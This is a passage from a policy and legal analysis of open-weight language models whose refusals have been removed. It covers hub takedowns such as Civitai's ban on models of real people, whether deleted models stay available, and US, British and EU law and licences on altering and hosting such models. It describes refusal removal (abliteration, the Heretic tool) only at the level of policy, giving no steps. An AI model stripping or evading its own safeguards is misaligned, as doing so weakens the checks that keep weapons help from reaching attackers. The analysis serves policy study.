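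GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is a partial precedent. When GitHub removed the Exchange code, which attacked a Microsoft product, some users suspected that Microsoft's interests had influenced the decision. But GitHub has also resisted pressure. In 2020 the American recording industry demanded that it take down youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos. GitHub complied at first, then restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice. It also set aside a million dollars to help developers fight similar demands, which a small company might not have been able to afford.

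There is no sign so far that the sale has changed what Hugging Face removes. Hive Security found no evidence linking the GLM-5.3 decision to Nvidia. Some users still expect stricter rules or even a shutdown, and a few tech bloggers have urged people to save their favourite models while they can. Delangue, the hub's chief executive, replied to one of them, "We're not going anywhere!"

A concern for supporters of the weapons-refusal norm is that a hub that gives in more easily to removal requests might also remove models that have nothing to do with weapons. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let users produce audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff relied on a clause in the underlying software's licence that prohibited political use. The company first hid the details of the request and later attributed it to the rights holder, and Gorwa and Veale could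 not establish whether officials had been involved. GitHub had received demands from China over similar software in 2021, but apparently left many of the projects available outside the country.

The Xi model put nobody's life at risk, and in many countries it would count as legitimate satire. A hub with vague rules can give in to whoever applies the most pressure, and a government may push as hard against mockery as against chemical weapons. A narrow, published ban on models made or promoted for weapons of mass destruction would give Hugging Face's staff a basis for removing those models and a clearer basis for refusing unrelated demands.

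## Does taking a model down make it unavailable?

A hub may delete a model to make the file impossible to get, or to make it harder to find, more trouble to use and less respectable to share. The first aim is no longer realistic once strangers have downloaded copies. Critics of takedowns usually point to surviving copies, but these show only that the first aim has failed. The best evidence on both aims comes from a mass deletion in 2025 that concerned images of real people, not weapons.

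### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, the hub for image models, used to let people upload small add-on models that made an image generator produce images of a particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, surveyed 221,304 items on the site and flagged 33,804 of them, about 15 per cent, as imitations of real people. Civitai had always forbidden sexual images made without consent, but users could download its models and make such images elsewhere.

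The pressure came from Civitai's card payment processor. Early in May 2025, Civitai tried to satisfy it by banning several kinds of extreme content. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site also stopped users earning money from content that imitated real people, and made that content harder to find. The processor left anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users could no longer start new memberships or buy the site currency used to generate images.

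On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and also cites new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban also covered harmless pictures, such as fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

Payment companies got Civitai to change its rules after two years of critical press reports had failed to. Civitai depended on card payments, one supplier could stop them within days, and the possible replacements set a condition and a deadline. When the new rules failed to keep the processor, users asked why the site did not restore the old ones. Civitai replied that doing so would immediately end its chance of accepting cards again. The company did not have to be persuaded that the models were wrong,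 and it said publicly that it valued them.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and its users organised to save them. By July, 404 Media had used a list supplied by Wagner and Cetinic to find more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth, on Hugging Face. More must survive, because other copies are on private computers or circulate in private groups.

However, the people trying to save the models did not think they had succeeded. Civitai had promised uploaders a short period of access before removal, but many models disappeared sooner than the archivists expected. One archivist told Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, that "many thousands" could not be backed up. A prolific maker of non-consensual images complained in a chat channel of being affected by the removals. These are two people's remarks, but neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the ban's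 success.

The copies on Hugging Face had generic names, so searching the hub for a celebrity would not turn them up. That made them less visible to both newcomers and moderators. In any case, Hugging Face's policy did not expressly forbid models of real people.

Much of the trade continued. Many users moved to another model-sharing site, until it too restricted the same content under pressure from payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported in July. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reported that Civitai still hosted old requests for fake images of real people, and the responses to them, in early 2026. Civitai also kept its other explicit content. In October 2025 it relaunched a separate family-friendly site that accepts cards and promised that the original would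 stay "freedom-first".

### The redistributor that disappeared

Triangle104 was the second-largest redistributor of uncensored language models in the 10a Labs survey, with 936 compressed copies, or 11 per cent of the total. Some time after data collection ended in March 2026, its profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face.

Nobody has explained why Triangle104's account disappeared. A saved copy of its profile shows that it was nearly inactive, with one new model in about seven months. Hugging Face may have closed the account, or its owner may have deleted it. A crackdown on uncensored models seems less likely, because the largest redistributor had published three times as many copies and 10a Labs mentions no action against that account. But a crackdown can't be ruled out, and without a public reason, other redistributors could not learn from the disappearance what Hugging Face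 forbids.

10a Labs cites the case as proof that removal does not reduce supply and says that the copies "continue to persist", but it did not measure this. The inference is reasonable because Triangle104 repackaged other people's models, and those originals did not depend on its account. Without Triangle104's 936 copies, the survey's average falls from about 2.4 compressed copies per original to about 2.1. Anyone with an original can also make a new compressed copy.

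Some models are easier to remove than the average suggests. The copies cluster around a few popular producers, so many originals probably have one copy or none, and deleting such a model's page might remove it from public view. The profile also listed Triangle104's own merges, which perhaps nobody else kept. A deleted model stays available only if someone copied it, and people copy the strongest and most popular models first, which are also the ones that matter most for weapons.

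Producers, including Heretic's author, are also preparing for takedowns. The Heretic Project says it is "under attack" and has published an assessment of its own weak points. It marked access to models red because nearly all of them are on Hugging Face. So the people with the most to lose from a takedown think it would hurt them. They also have more warning than Civitai's users had, which gives them time to make copies.

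Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc* reports that the Heretic project withdrew its versions of Meta's Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf. The article is unsigned and is weak evidence. If the report is correct, the withdrawal covered only the pages that the project controlled, not the models that hundreds of other people have made with Heretic.

### Fewer casual users

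No one has counted how many people gave up after the Civitai ban. Researchers have measured similar effects on social media, where posts are easier to track than private use of a file.

In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and one that was openly racist. *You Can't Stay Here*, a 2017 paper by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues, examined the effects. More of the forums' members than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech. The other Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The study could not show what the people who left did elsewhere.

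In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against their forums. One was made up of Donald Trump's supporters and the other of "incels", men who resent being unable to find partners. Both new sites had fewer posts, active members and newcomers than the Reddit forums, but the language on the Trump supporters' site showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

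The fall in newcomers is probably the finding that applies best to models. People who have never used an uncensored model tend to take whatever a familiar site shows first, and removing the model prevents that first encounter. The 80 per cent figure doesn't carry over, because a forum loses much of its value when its members scatter. A model works equally well for one person or a thousand, so someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one working copy.

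An invented example shows why losing the casual users could still matter. Suppose 10,000 people download an altered model for fiction or coding and five download it for help with a weapon. If removal puts off 80 per cent of the first group but only one person in the second, 2,000 harmless users and four dangerous ones remain. The number of dangerous users has barely changed, but they have gone from about one downloader in 2,000 to about one in 500. Sharing the file also becomes harder to pass off as an ordinary hobby, so disapproval could have more effect. But 8,000 people who had done nothing wrong would go without the model.

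The remaining users might gather where nobody objects to anything, as may have happened on the Trump supporters' site. The few who want weapons help could then meet encouragement instead of disapproval.

### Payments, defaults, cloud providers and hosted services

Payment companies have power only over services that take payments. They could hurt Venice.ai or Abliteration.ai much as they hurt Civitai, but they can't stop a hobbyist from giving models away, and Hugging Face does not charge for downloads. Payment companies also censor clumsily. PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'* describes a small games site that came under similar pressure over sexual content and said it had "limited ability to push back" compared with Valve, which runs a much larger games shop. Companies that decide by what makes them uncomfortable might well drop a chemistry teaching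 service along with one that helps people make nerve agents.

Default lists affect people who never made a deliberate choice, such as the many programmers who use Dolphin because Ollama offers it. If Ollama replaced Dolphin with a version that refused weapons questions and little else, many of them would probably install it without noticing, and there would be no deletion to protest. Only 109 of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs found use the producer whose models attract the most compressed copies, but they have collected 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars. The builders of the most popular software therefore seem to choose their models deliberately, and a new default would not change their choice.

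A hosted service has the most direct control over requests, but its suppliers also have some. In 2023, OctoML ran Civitai's image generator on rented Amazon machines. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML's executives had said some of the images could count as child pornography. After that reporting, the companies tightened their safeguards, and OctoML then ended the relationship.

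Companies that can moderate the models they host do not always do so. Hugging Face lets people run models on its own machines through a feature called Spaces, which it could moderate as strictly as any commercial chatbot. In the summer of 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools there. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of them undressed the woman in a test picture, and that only 3 per cent of the Spaces the group audited checked their output.

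Cloud providers, which rent out computers by the hour, know who is paying and can close an account, but they do not usually look at what a customer runs. If they did, hospitals and companies that rent machines for confidential work would object. A provider could still act on a complaint or a police request without reading everyone's data.

### Large models are harder to keep and run

The size of a model file follows from a short calculation:

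size in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up 500. The table shows what these sizes mean for somebody who wants to keep or share a copy, using a price from Hugging Face's *Storage limits* and a limit of 11.2 terabytes that one redistributor mentioned to another.

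| | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Time to download at 100 megabits a second | About 5 minutes | About 11 hours |
| Extra public storage at $12 per terabyte a month | About 5 cents | $6 |
| Copies that fit within 11.2 terabytes | 2,800 | 22 |
| What it takes to run | An ordinary laptop | Specialised hardware, usually rented |

Storage limits already affect which models hobbyists keep, though a cost of six dollars a month will not stop a determined person. QuantStack, a group that makes compressed copies of models, announced in December 2025 that it had to stop uploading because it had reached Hugging Face's limit for public files. An account called John1604 deleted its copy of a Chinese model because it took up nearly a terabyte and had too few downloads to justify the space. In *QUANTING UPDATE*, a Hugging Face discussion, redistributors talked about deleting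 old copies, and one feared that older models might become hard or impossible to find.

None of these deletions were related to safety. They suggest that Hugging Face could make altered copies of the largest models scarcer by declining to store them for free, without banning anything. In its guidance, Hugging Face already asks people who upload large models to make them as useful to the community as possible. It would have to apply any such limit openly, or producers would reasonably see it as disguised censorship.

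Access to large models can be restricted at more points. For a small model that runs on a laptop, the hub is the last party that can restrict access. Someone who wants to use a trillion-parameter model usually has to rent a machine or pay a hosted service for as long as the work lasts. The hosted service can refuse weapons questions, the cloud provider can close the account, and either one has payment records it could give the police. The payment company can also cut off the hosted service.

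These openings are most useful now, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly large. An attacker who used a small model would avoid nearly all of these openings but get worse answers. As small models improve, attackers will give up less by using them. Removing an altered copy of a very large model within hours of its upload, before many people have downloaded it, would therefore probably achieve more than removing thousands of old, small ones.

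## Is it illegal to remove a model's refusals, or to use the result?

As of October 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to make it a crime just to remove a language model's refusals. Criminal law applies when somebody intends to help with a weapon, knows that a particular person is planning to use one, or begins to obtain one. A developer's licence may also forbid the alteration, but breaking it is a private matter between the developer and the person who altered the model.

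### The American offences

Prosecutors in the United States would have to use weapons and terrorism laws that Congress wrote before such models existed. The closest is section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, passed in 1999. It grew out of the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours. *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the section creates two offences. One is distributing information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that somebody use the information for a federal crime of violence. The other is giving such information to someone while knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime. Companies can commit both offences, and neither requires an attack to take place. The rule also appears in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*,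 which reproduces the Code as it stood during the present Congress.

The other offences concern the weapons themselves and support for terrorists.

| Section of title 18 | What it forbids | What the person must know or intend | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 842(p), intent | Distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intends its use for a federal crime of violence | 20 years |
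| 842(p), knowledge | Giving such information to a particular person | Knows that this person intends such a crime | 20 years |
| 175 | Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Acts knowingly, for use as a weapon | Life |
| 229 | Developing, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or assisting anyone to do so | Acts knowingly | Any number of years; life or the death penalty if somebody dies |
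| 2339A | Giving material support for listed terrorist crimes, which include those under 175 and 229 | Knows or intends that the support is for such a crime | 15 years, or life if somebody dies |
| 2339B | Giving material support to a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist | Knows of the designation or of the group's terrorism | 20 years, or life if somebody dies |

Material support covers training, expert advice and property, including intangible property, so it could include a model. Section 2339B is the easiest to break without intending an attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government apply it to people who wanted to teach designated groups peaceful skills. A producer who knowingly prepared an uncensored model for such a group would be at serious legal risk, even if the group had asked for help with translation. But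 the law does not cover independent activity, and posting a model publicly is very different from working for a group.

### The person who uses the model

In the United States, it is not generally a crime to ask a model about weapons or to receive an answer. Someone who acquires a pathogen or a toxic chemical for use as a weapon breaks section 175 or 229, whatever source they learned from. Before that point, prosecutors can charge an attempt, which requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime. Ordering materials for an attack would usually count as a substantial step, but spending an evening asking a model questions probably would not.

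Prosecutors can often act earlier when several people are involved, because agreeing to commit the crime is itself an offence. A model is not a person, so it cannot conspire. Someone who would once have needed a human adviser, and risked a conspiracy charge as soon as the two agreed on a plan, can now get some of the same advice from a model without committing that offence. If the police find the user, conversations saved on the laptop may help to prove intent.

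British law covers private preparation more widely. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, or view online, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum of 15 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove a plot. A person with a reasonable excuse, such as academic research, has a defence. A saved answer explaining how to carry out an attack could fall under this section. The model file is a less clear case because a file of numbers is not obviously a record of any particular fact.

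The European Union's 2017 directive on terrorism requires most member states to punish people who receive instruction in weapons or hazardous substances in order to commit a terrorist offence. Under its preamble, studying alone on the internet can count. A court might well treat lessons from a chatbot the same way, but prosecutors would still have to prove the terrorist purpose.

### A hobbyist and a stranger

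Suppose an American hobbyist removes the refusals from a capable open-weight model and publishes the copy for fiction writers, with a warning against illegal use. A year later, a stranger uses it to plan a chemical attack, and the police find the model on the stranger's laptop.

If the stranger has tried to obtain the chemicals, prosecutors have a straightforward case under section 229. On these facts, their case against the hobbyist is weak, because the hobbyist neither wanted the attack nor knew about the stranger. The hobbyist probably realised that one of perhaps 10,000 downloaders might be dangerous, but section 842(p) requires knowing what the particular recipient intends.

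| What the hobbyist does | Likely position under section 842(p) | Other legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the model for fiction, with a warning | No offence | Victims could sue for carelessness, with poor prospects |
| Publishes the same file and offers it to people planning attacks | An offence if prosecutors can prove intent, even if nobody uses the model | Victims could sue for aiding the attack |
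| Learns of the stranger's plan, then supplies the model and helps to run it | An offence, because the hobbyist knows the recipient's purpose | Charges of material support and of assisting with a chemical weapon |
| Learns of the plan after the download and says nothing | Probably no offence | Small, because federal law seldom punishes silence alone |

The hobbyist in the second and third rows could also argue that section 842(p) concerns information "pertaining to" a weapon, whereas a general model is a tool for producing text. Prosecutors could reply that a model contains a great deal of information, some of it about weapons, and that the section applies even if only part of the information pertains to weapons. No court seems to have decided this. The argument might matter less in the third row, where the general rules on aiding a crime would also apply.

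### What a manual for murderers decided

In the leading American case on publishers and violent crime, the families of three murder victims sued Paladin Enterprises, the publisher of a manual called *Hit Man*. In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and the boy's nurse, Janice Saunders. Perry had followed many of the manual's instructions. Mildred Horn's former husband had hired him in order to inherit the two million dollars Trevor had received for an earlier injury.

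To get a quick ruling on free speech, Paladin agreed, for the sake of argument, that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, had known they would use the book to plan murders, and had assisted Perry in particular. The trial court dismissed the case because it found that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, barred the claim. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). The First Amendment protects people who argue in the abstract for breaking the law, but Judge Luttig's opinion held that it does not protect a publisher who intentionally gives criminals detailed practical help.

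*Murder By the Book*, by the SPLC, an American civil rights organisation, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal. The parties settled in 1999, before a jury decided whether Paladin was liable.

A lawyer for the stranger's victims could use much of this opinion. Luttig held that a publisher with a criminal purpose can't escape liability just because it addressed a wide audience. He relied on *United States v. Barnett* (1982), in which another court refused a free speech defence to someone who used the post to sell instructions for making illegal drugs to customers he had never met. He also cited *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), in which the court held that the First Amendment didn't protect people who distributed a computer program for recording illegal bets, because the program was too closely tied to the crime. Luttig worried that the opposite rule would let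 people publish plans for poisoning a city's water supply.

The hobbyist's lawyer would answer that Paladin conceded it intended to help murderers. Few producers of uncensored models would admit to such an intent, and most could truthfully deny it. *Hit Man* was written for one kind of reader, whereas an uncensored model can also write a novel or debug a program. Judge Luttig accepted that the First Amendment may in some cases bar liability based only on foreseeing, or even knowing, that somebody could misuse information. He thought this protection mattered most for those who publish to a large and varied audience.

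Recent Supreme Court decisions also favour the hobbyist, though they concern different statutes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that families of a terrorism victim could not sue social media companies merely because Islamic State had used services that were open to everyone. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers by continuing to supply dealers they knew were breaking the law. A producer who knows only that some unidentified person will misuse a model looks much more like these companies than like Paladin.

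Section 842(p) requires intent or knowledge, which leaves a wide range of conduct unpunished. A producer who suspects that an altered model could help with a weapon, publishes it anyway and never asks who wants it is arguably reckless, but recklessness does not meet that requirement. Congress chose this limit deliberately. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department had told Congress in 1997 that an indiscriminate ban on bomb-making information would breach the First Amendment.

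### Is a model file speech?

If a state banned uncensored models, producers would probably argue that the ban violated their right to free speech. Several American courts have treated computer code as speech, including a federal appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over publishing encryption software. Other courts have agreed but given the government more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

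A case about guns has narrowed the argument. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing a pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun maker. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, recounts how the company and a gun rights group challenged the law as a restriction on speech. In February, Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) affirmed the dismissal of their claim. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. It did not decide whether these files were of that kind, because the company had not described them in enough detail.

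The ruling lets a state argue that a file which only operates a machine is not speech, but Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that it also improved technology companies' chances of protecting code that a judge considers expressive. The decision binds federal courts in only a few eastern states. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness, and claimed that the appeals courts disagree on this. The justices had not agreed to take the case when Josh C reported the petition in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

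Model weights are hard to classify as expressive or functional. Nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning, so a court could easily call them functional. But the weights produce language, and a developer can alter them to make a point, as Perplexity arguably did with R1 1776. A judge who found such models expressive would then have to decide whether preventing mass killing justified the restriction and whether the law restricted more than necessary. A ban on all uncensored models would probably fail the second test, since most are used for role-play and coding.

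The New Jersey law also shows that a rule can change how an identifiable publisher distributes its files without stopping it from distributing them elsewhere. Defense Distributed took its files down after the state's first warning letter, later mailed them on memory sticks, and resumed online distribution in 2020. It now screens visitors and excludes unlicensed people in New Jersey.

### The European rule on modifiers

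Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop a model and place it on the market. A provider must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The largest models also count as posing systemic risk, and their providers must assess and reduce dangers such as help with weapons.

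Somebody who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 say this happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses computing power:

computing used for the modification > one third of the computing used to train the original

To see how far refusal removal falls below this, suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per fragment.

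Original training: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning on 10 million fragments: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tuning would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Abliteration typically uses even less computing because it involves no ordinary training. If a modifier can't find out how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes fixed numbers, but the lowest is still about 70,000 times the computing used for the fine-tuning in this example. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at present.

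Computing power is a sensible measure of whether somebody has built what is practically a new model, but a bad measure of whether they have made a model more dangerous, because removing refusals takes very little of it and may raise the risk considerably. Since the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could in principle argue that a particular small alteration changed a model's systemic risk. That would surprise producers who relied on the published number, and a rule based on behaviour could turn thousands of people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes into providers.

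The Act also concerns models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a student who gives away an altered model as a hobby may have no duties under it, however much computing power they used.

Civil liability in Europe could go further. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market as its manufacturer. A company that sold an altered model might therefore have to compensate people injured by a defect in it. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which is how most producers release altered models. Courts would also have to decide whether answering a criminal's question is a defect in a model marketed as never refusing.

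### What licences forbid

A developer can forbid more than the criminal law does. Many publish an acceptable-use policy, a list of things users must not do with a model. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compares the policies of 30 developers. Six explicitly banned content about weapons: the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stability AI listed more than 45 forbidden uses, while the institute behind the open model Falcon 180B banned little beyond harming minors, disinformation and harassment. Many policies also forbid anything illegal, which covers making a chemical weapon but not necessarily asking about one.

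Some policies cover the alteration itself. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures. Anyone who publishes an abliterated Llama 3.2 therefore probably breaches the policy, even if nobody asks the model about weapons.

Whether such a term binds the next user depends on the licence. Meta's older licences and Google's Gemma licence extend their restrictions to derived versions, although people who adapt models often drop those restrictions. MIT and Apache 2.0, two standard open-source licences, permit almost any use and let people release altered versions under different terms.

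Only the developer or another owner of rights in the model can normally enforce the licence. A victim of an attack cannot sue for breach of a contract between Meta and a hobbyist. Even the developer may have trouble enforcing it, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights that a machine produced through training. An American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that the owner of open-source software can enforce licence conditions through copyright, but people wrote that software. If weights have no copyright, the licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party without agreeing to the terms.

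According to Klyman, as of April 2024 no court had tested the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licences, which forbid listed harms, and few people had the job of enforcing them. No developer appears to have sued a producer of uncensored models since then for removing refusals or allowing weapons use. The closest case is a reported notice on Meta's behalf that led the Heretic project to withdraw its Llama versions. If the report is accurate, it suggests that a notice can work against a project with a known author. Klyman also thinks a clear policy discourages some misuse even without enforcement, because most users are not trying to cause harm.

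*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have since switched to Apache 2.0, so they can no longer object to weapons use under the licences of their new models. Some leading Chinese developers, by contrast, have become more restrictive. MiniMax M3 comes with a list of prohibited uses, and companies that run or fine-tune Kimi K3 for customers need a commercial agreement.

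GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Abliteration.ai and others have altered, has a new licence that expressly allows people to fine-tune it and publish derivatives. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, describes the text as nearly identical to the MIT licence. An added clause requires a company that sells access to models to pass a security review by the developer, Z.ai, before using GLM-5.3 or a derivative commercially, if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above 10 billion dollars over any twelve months.

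Z.ai decides what the review covers, so it could ask a large American cloud company about safeguards against weapons use. But the clause doesn't mention weapons or refusals, and it doesn't affect hobbyists or a start-up of Abliteration.ai's size. Brand and Lambert note that the English text leaves "affiliates" undefined. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence, without this condition, and by early September it had more than four times as many downloads as the larger model. The threshold makes more sense as a way to control the largest competitors than as a restraint on misuse, although Z.ai may have had both in mind.

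An earlier licence from the same family of models, *The GLM-130B License* from the GLM-130B Model Team, was much stricter. It allowed only non-commercial research and forbade military or illegal use. Unlike GLM-5.3's licence, it would have let the developer object to a hosted service selling an uncensored version.

### Tools made to produce child abuse images

Britain has chosen to target the tool itself in the case of child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to create such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition covers programs and electronic information "made or adapted" for the purpose, so it can include a file of weights. A person has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the file was. The offence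 can apply only to conduct after it takes effect, which may be later than the day a bill becomes law.

The offence covers both the person who alters the model and the person who keeps it, and prosecutors do not have to prove that either has created an image. But it does not cover a general model that can produce such an image unless somebody made or adapted the model for that purpose. It also concerns images, so it would not cover the altered version of Gemma 3 that wrote stories describing abuse.

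Amendments to the EU's AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The National Law Review reported that month that the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The Act's other prohibitions carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Act distinguishes models from systems. A website that undresses people in photographs is a system, while a file of weights on a hub usually becomes one only when somebody adds an interface. The ban therefore applies more readily to companies that offer such systems than to people who produce uncensored models.

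During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safeguards against making such images. A ban written that way gives companies a reason to keep refusals, since removing them means losing the exemption.

### Could a similar offence cover weapons?

Legislators could copy the British wording and make it a crime to make, adapt or supply an AI model designed to help people produce weapons of mass destruction. Such a law would be fairly easy to defend in court. It would apply to someone who fine-tuned a model on weapons data for attackers, and it could protect security research by exempting authorised testing, as the British government has also proposed for child abuse images. But it would affect hardly any existing uncensored models, because almost no producer designs or advertises one for weapons.

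The comparison with tools built to make child abuse images fails here because those tools have no lawful output, while a model that can explain how a nerve agent affects the body may help a doctor as well as an attacker.

A broader offence could ignore the producer's purpose and punish anyone who publishes a model that gives substantial help with such weapons and lacks safeguards against it. New Jersey's gun law similarly depends on what a file can do and who receives it. Anyone with a 3D printer can check whether a file makes a gun. But to find out whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, a hobbyist would need expert questions, expert graders and perhaps laboratory trials, and the testing itself could be dangerous or illegal. Courts are wary of criminal laws when ordinary people cannot tell whether they are breaking them.

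A government could get round this by listing the models the law covers. Bodies such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute already test open-weight models, and a law could make it an offence to publish a version of a listed model with its weapons refusals deliberately removed. Producers would know in advance which models the rule covered, and they could still remove refusals about sex, politics or violence in fiction. The law wouldn't cover the thousands of small models that can't help much with weapons. The main drawback is that attackers could use the list to find the models most useful to them. A producer who couldn't separate the weapons refusals from the rest would have to leave a listed model unaltered or break the law.

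These laws would do little about a producer in a country that did not adopt them, or about someone who alters a model at home and never shares it. They could, however, change what known producers do. Weidmann, for example, would have a strong reason to make Heretic's default settings comply. Hobbyists who publish under an account name have more to fear from the police than from critics, because a court can order the hub to hand over the account's records.

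## What does the law require of sites and services that offer altered models?

Courts and legislators treat sites that host altered language models differently from companies that sell a model's answers. Hugging Face stores files that other people made and uploaded. A site like this seldom has to act until it learns that a file is illegal, and an altered model is not illegal merely because it answers questions about weapons. Abliteration.ai altered a model itself and sells the answers it produces on the company's own machines. A company that does this has much weaker legal protection, though nobody seems to have tested this in court over weapons advice.

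### American hubs and Section 230

In the United States, a hub's main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It stops courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If victims of an attack sued a hub for storing the attacker's model, the hub would argue that the uploader provided the model, and a judge might well dismiss the case before hearing any evidence.

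The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* lists exceptions to this protection for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking. Prosecutors could therefore charge a hub whose staff knowingly supplied a model to somebody planning an attack. A developer could also demand that a hub remove an altered copy on copyright grounds, if copyright protects weights at all.

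It is uncertain whether a model counts as information. A victim's lawyer would stress Gorwa and Veale's point that it is also a tool. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim concerned a product and not published content. But Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and delivered it. Hugging Face charges nothing for downloads, and a file is easier than a battery to describe as information.

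Even without Section 230, the victims would have to show that the hub took a real part in the attack. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court held that aiding a crime means consciously and culpably taking part in it. The social media companies had not done so by treating Islamic State like any other user. The Court left a little room to hold a supplier liable for selling a terrorist group such "dangerous wares" that the sale itself amounts to help. A lawyer might argue that an altered copy of a very capable model qualifies, but a hub does not choose its downloaders and usually knows nothing about them.

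States cannot easily make hubs liable, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can, and in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act. The Act requires a site to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require the site to remove the model that made the image.

### What a notice can achieve in Europe and Britain

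The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting company that does not know it is storing illegal content, if it acts promptly once it finds out. Anyone can supply that knowledge by sending a notice that identifies the page and explains why it is illegal. The notice establishes knowledge only if a careful host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide what to do and tell the sender. Governments cannot require a host to search everything it stores.

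The notice system depends on the content breaking EU or national law. Suppose a chemist finds that an altered model gives accurate advice on a nerve agent and sends Hugging Face a notice with the test results. Hugging Face can accept the findings and still leave the model up, because the chemist cannot name a law that the file breaks. It might act because of its own content policy or fear of bad publicity, but the notice would not oblige it to.

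Under a 2021 EU regulation on terrorist content, national authorities can give a host one hour to remove instructions for making weapons, if the instructions serve a terrorist purpose. An altered model might write the same instructions on request, but the authorities could hardly use such an order against the model, because its file contains no finished instructions to remove.

The Digital Services Act requires a host that comes across signs of a crime threatening someone's life to tell the police promptly. If somebody asked on a model's discussion page which version would be best for planning a chemical attack, Hugging Face would probably have to report the question, but it could leave the model up.

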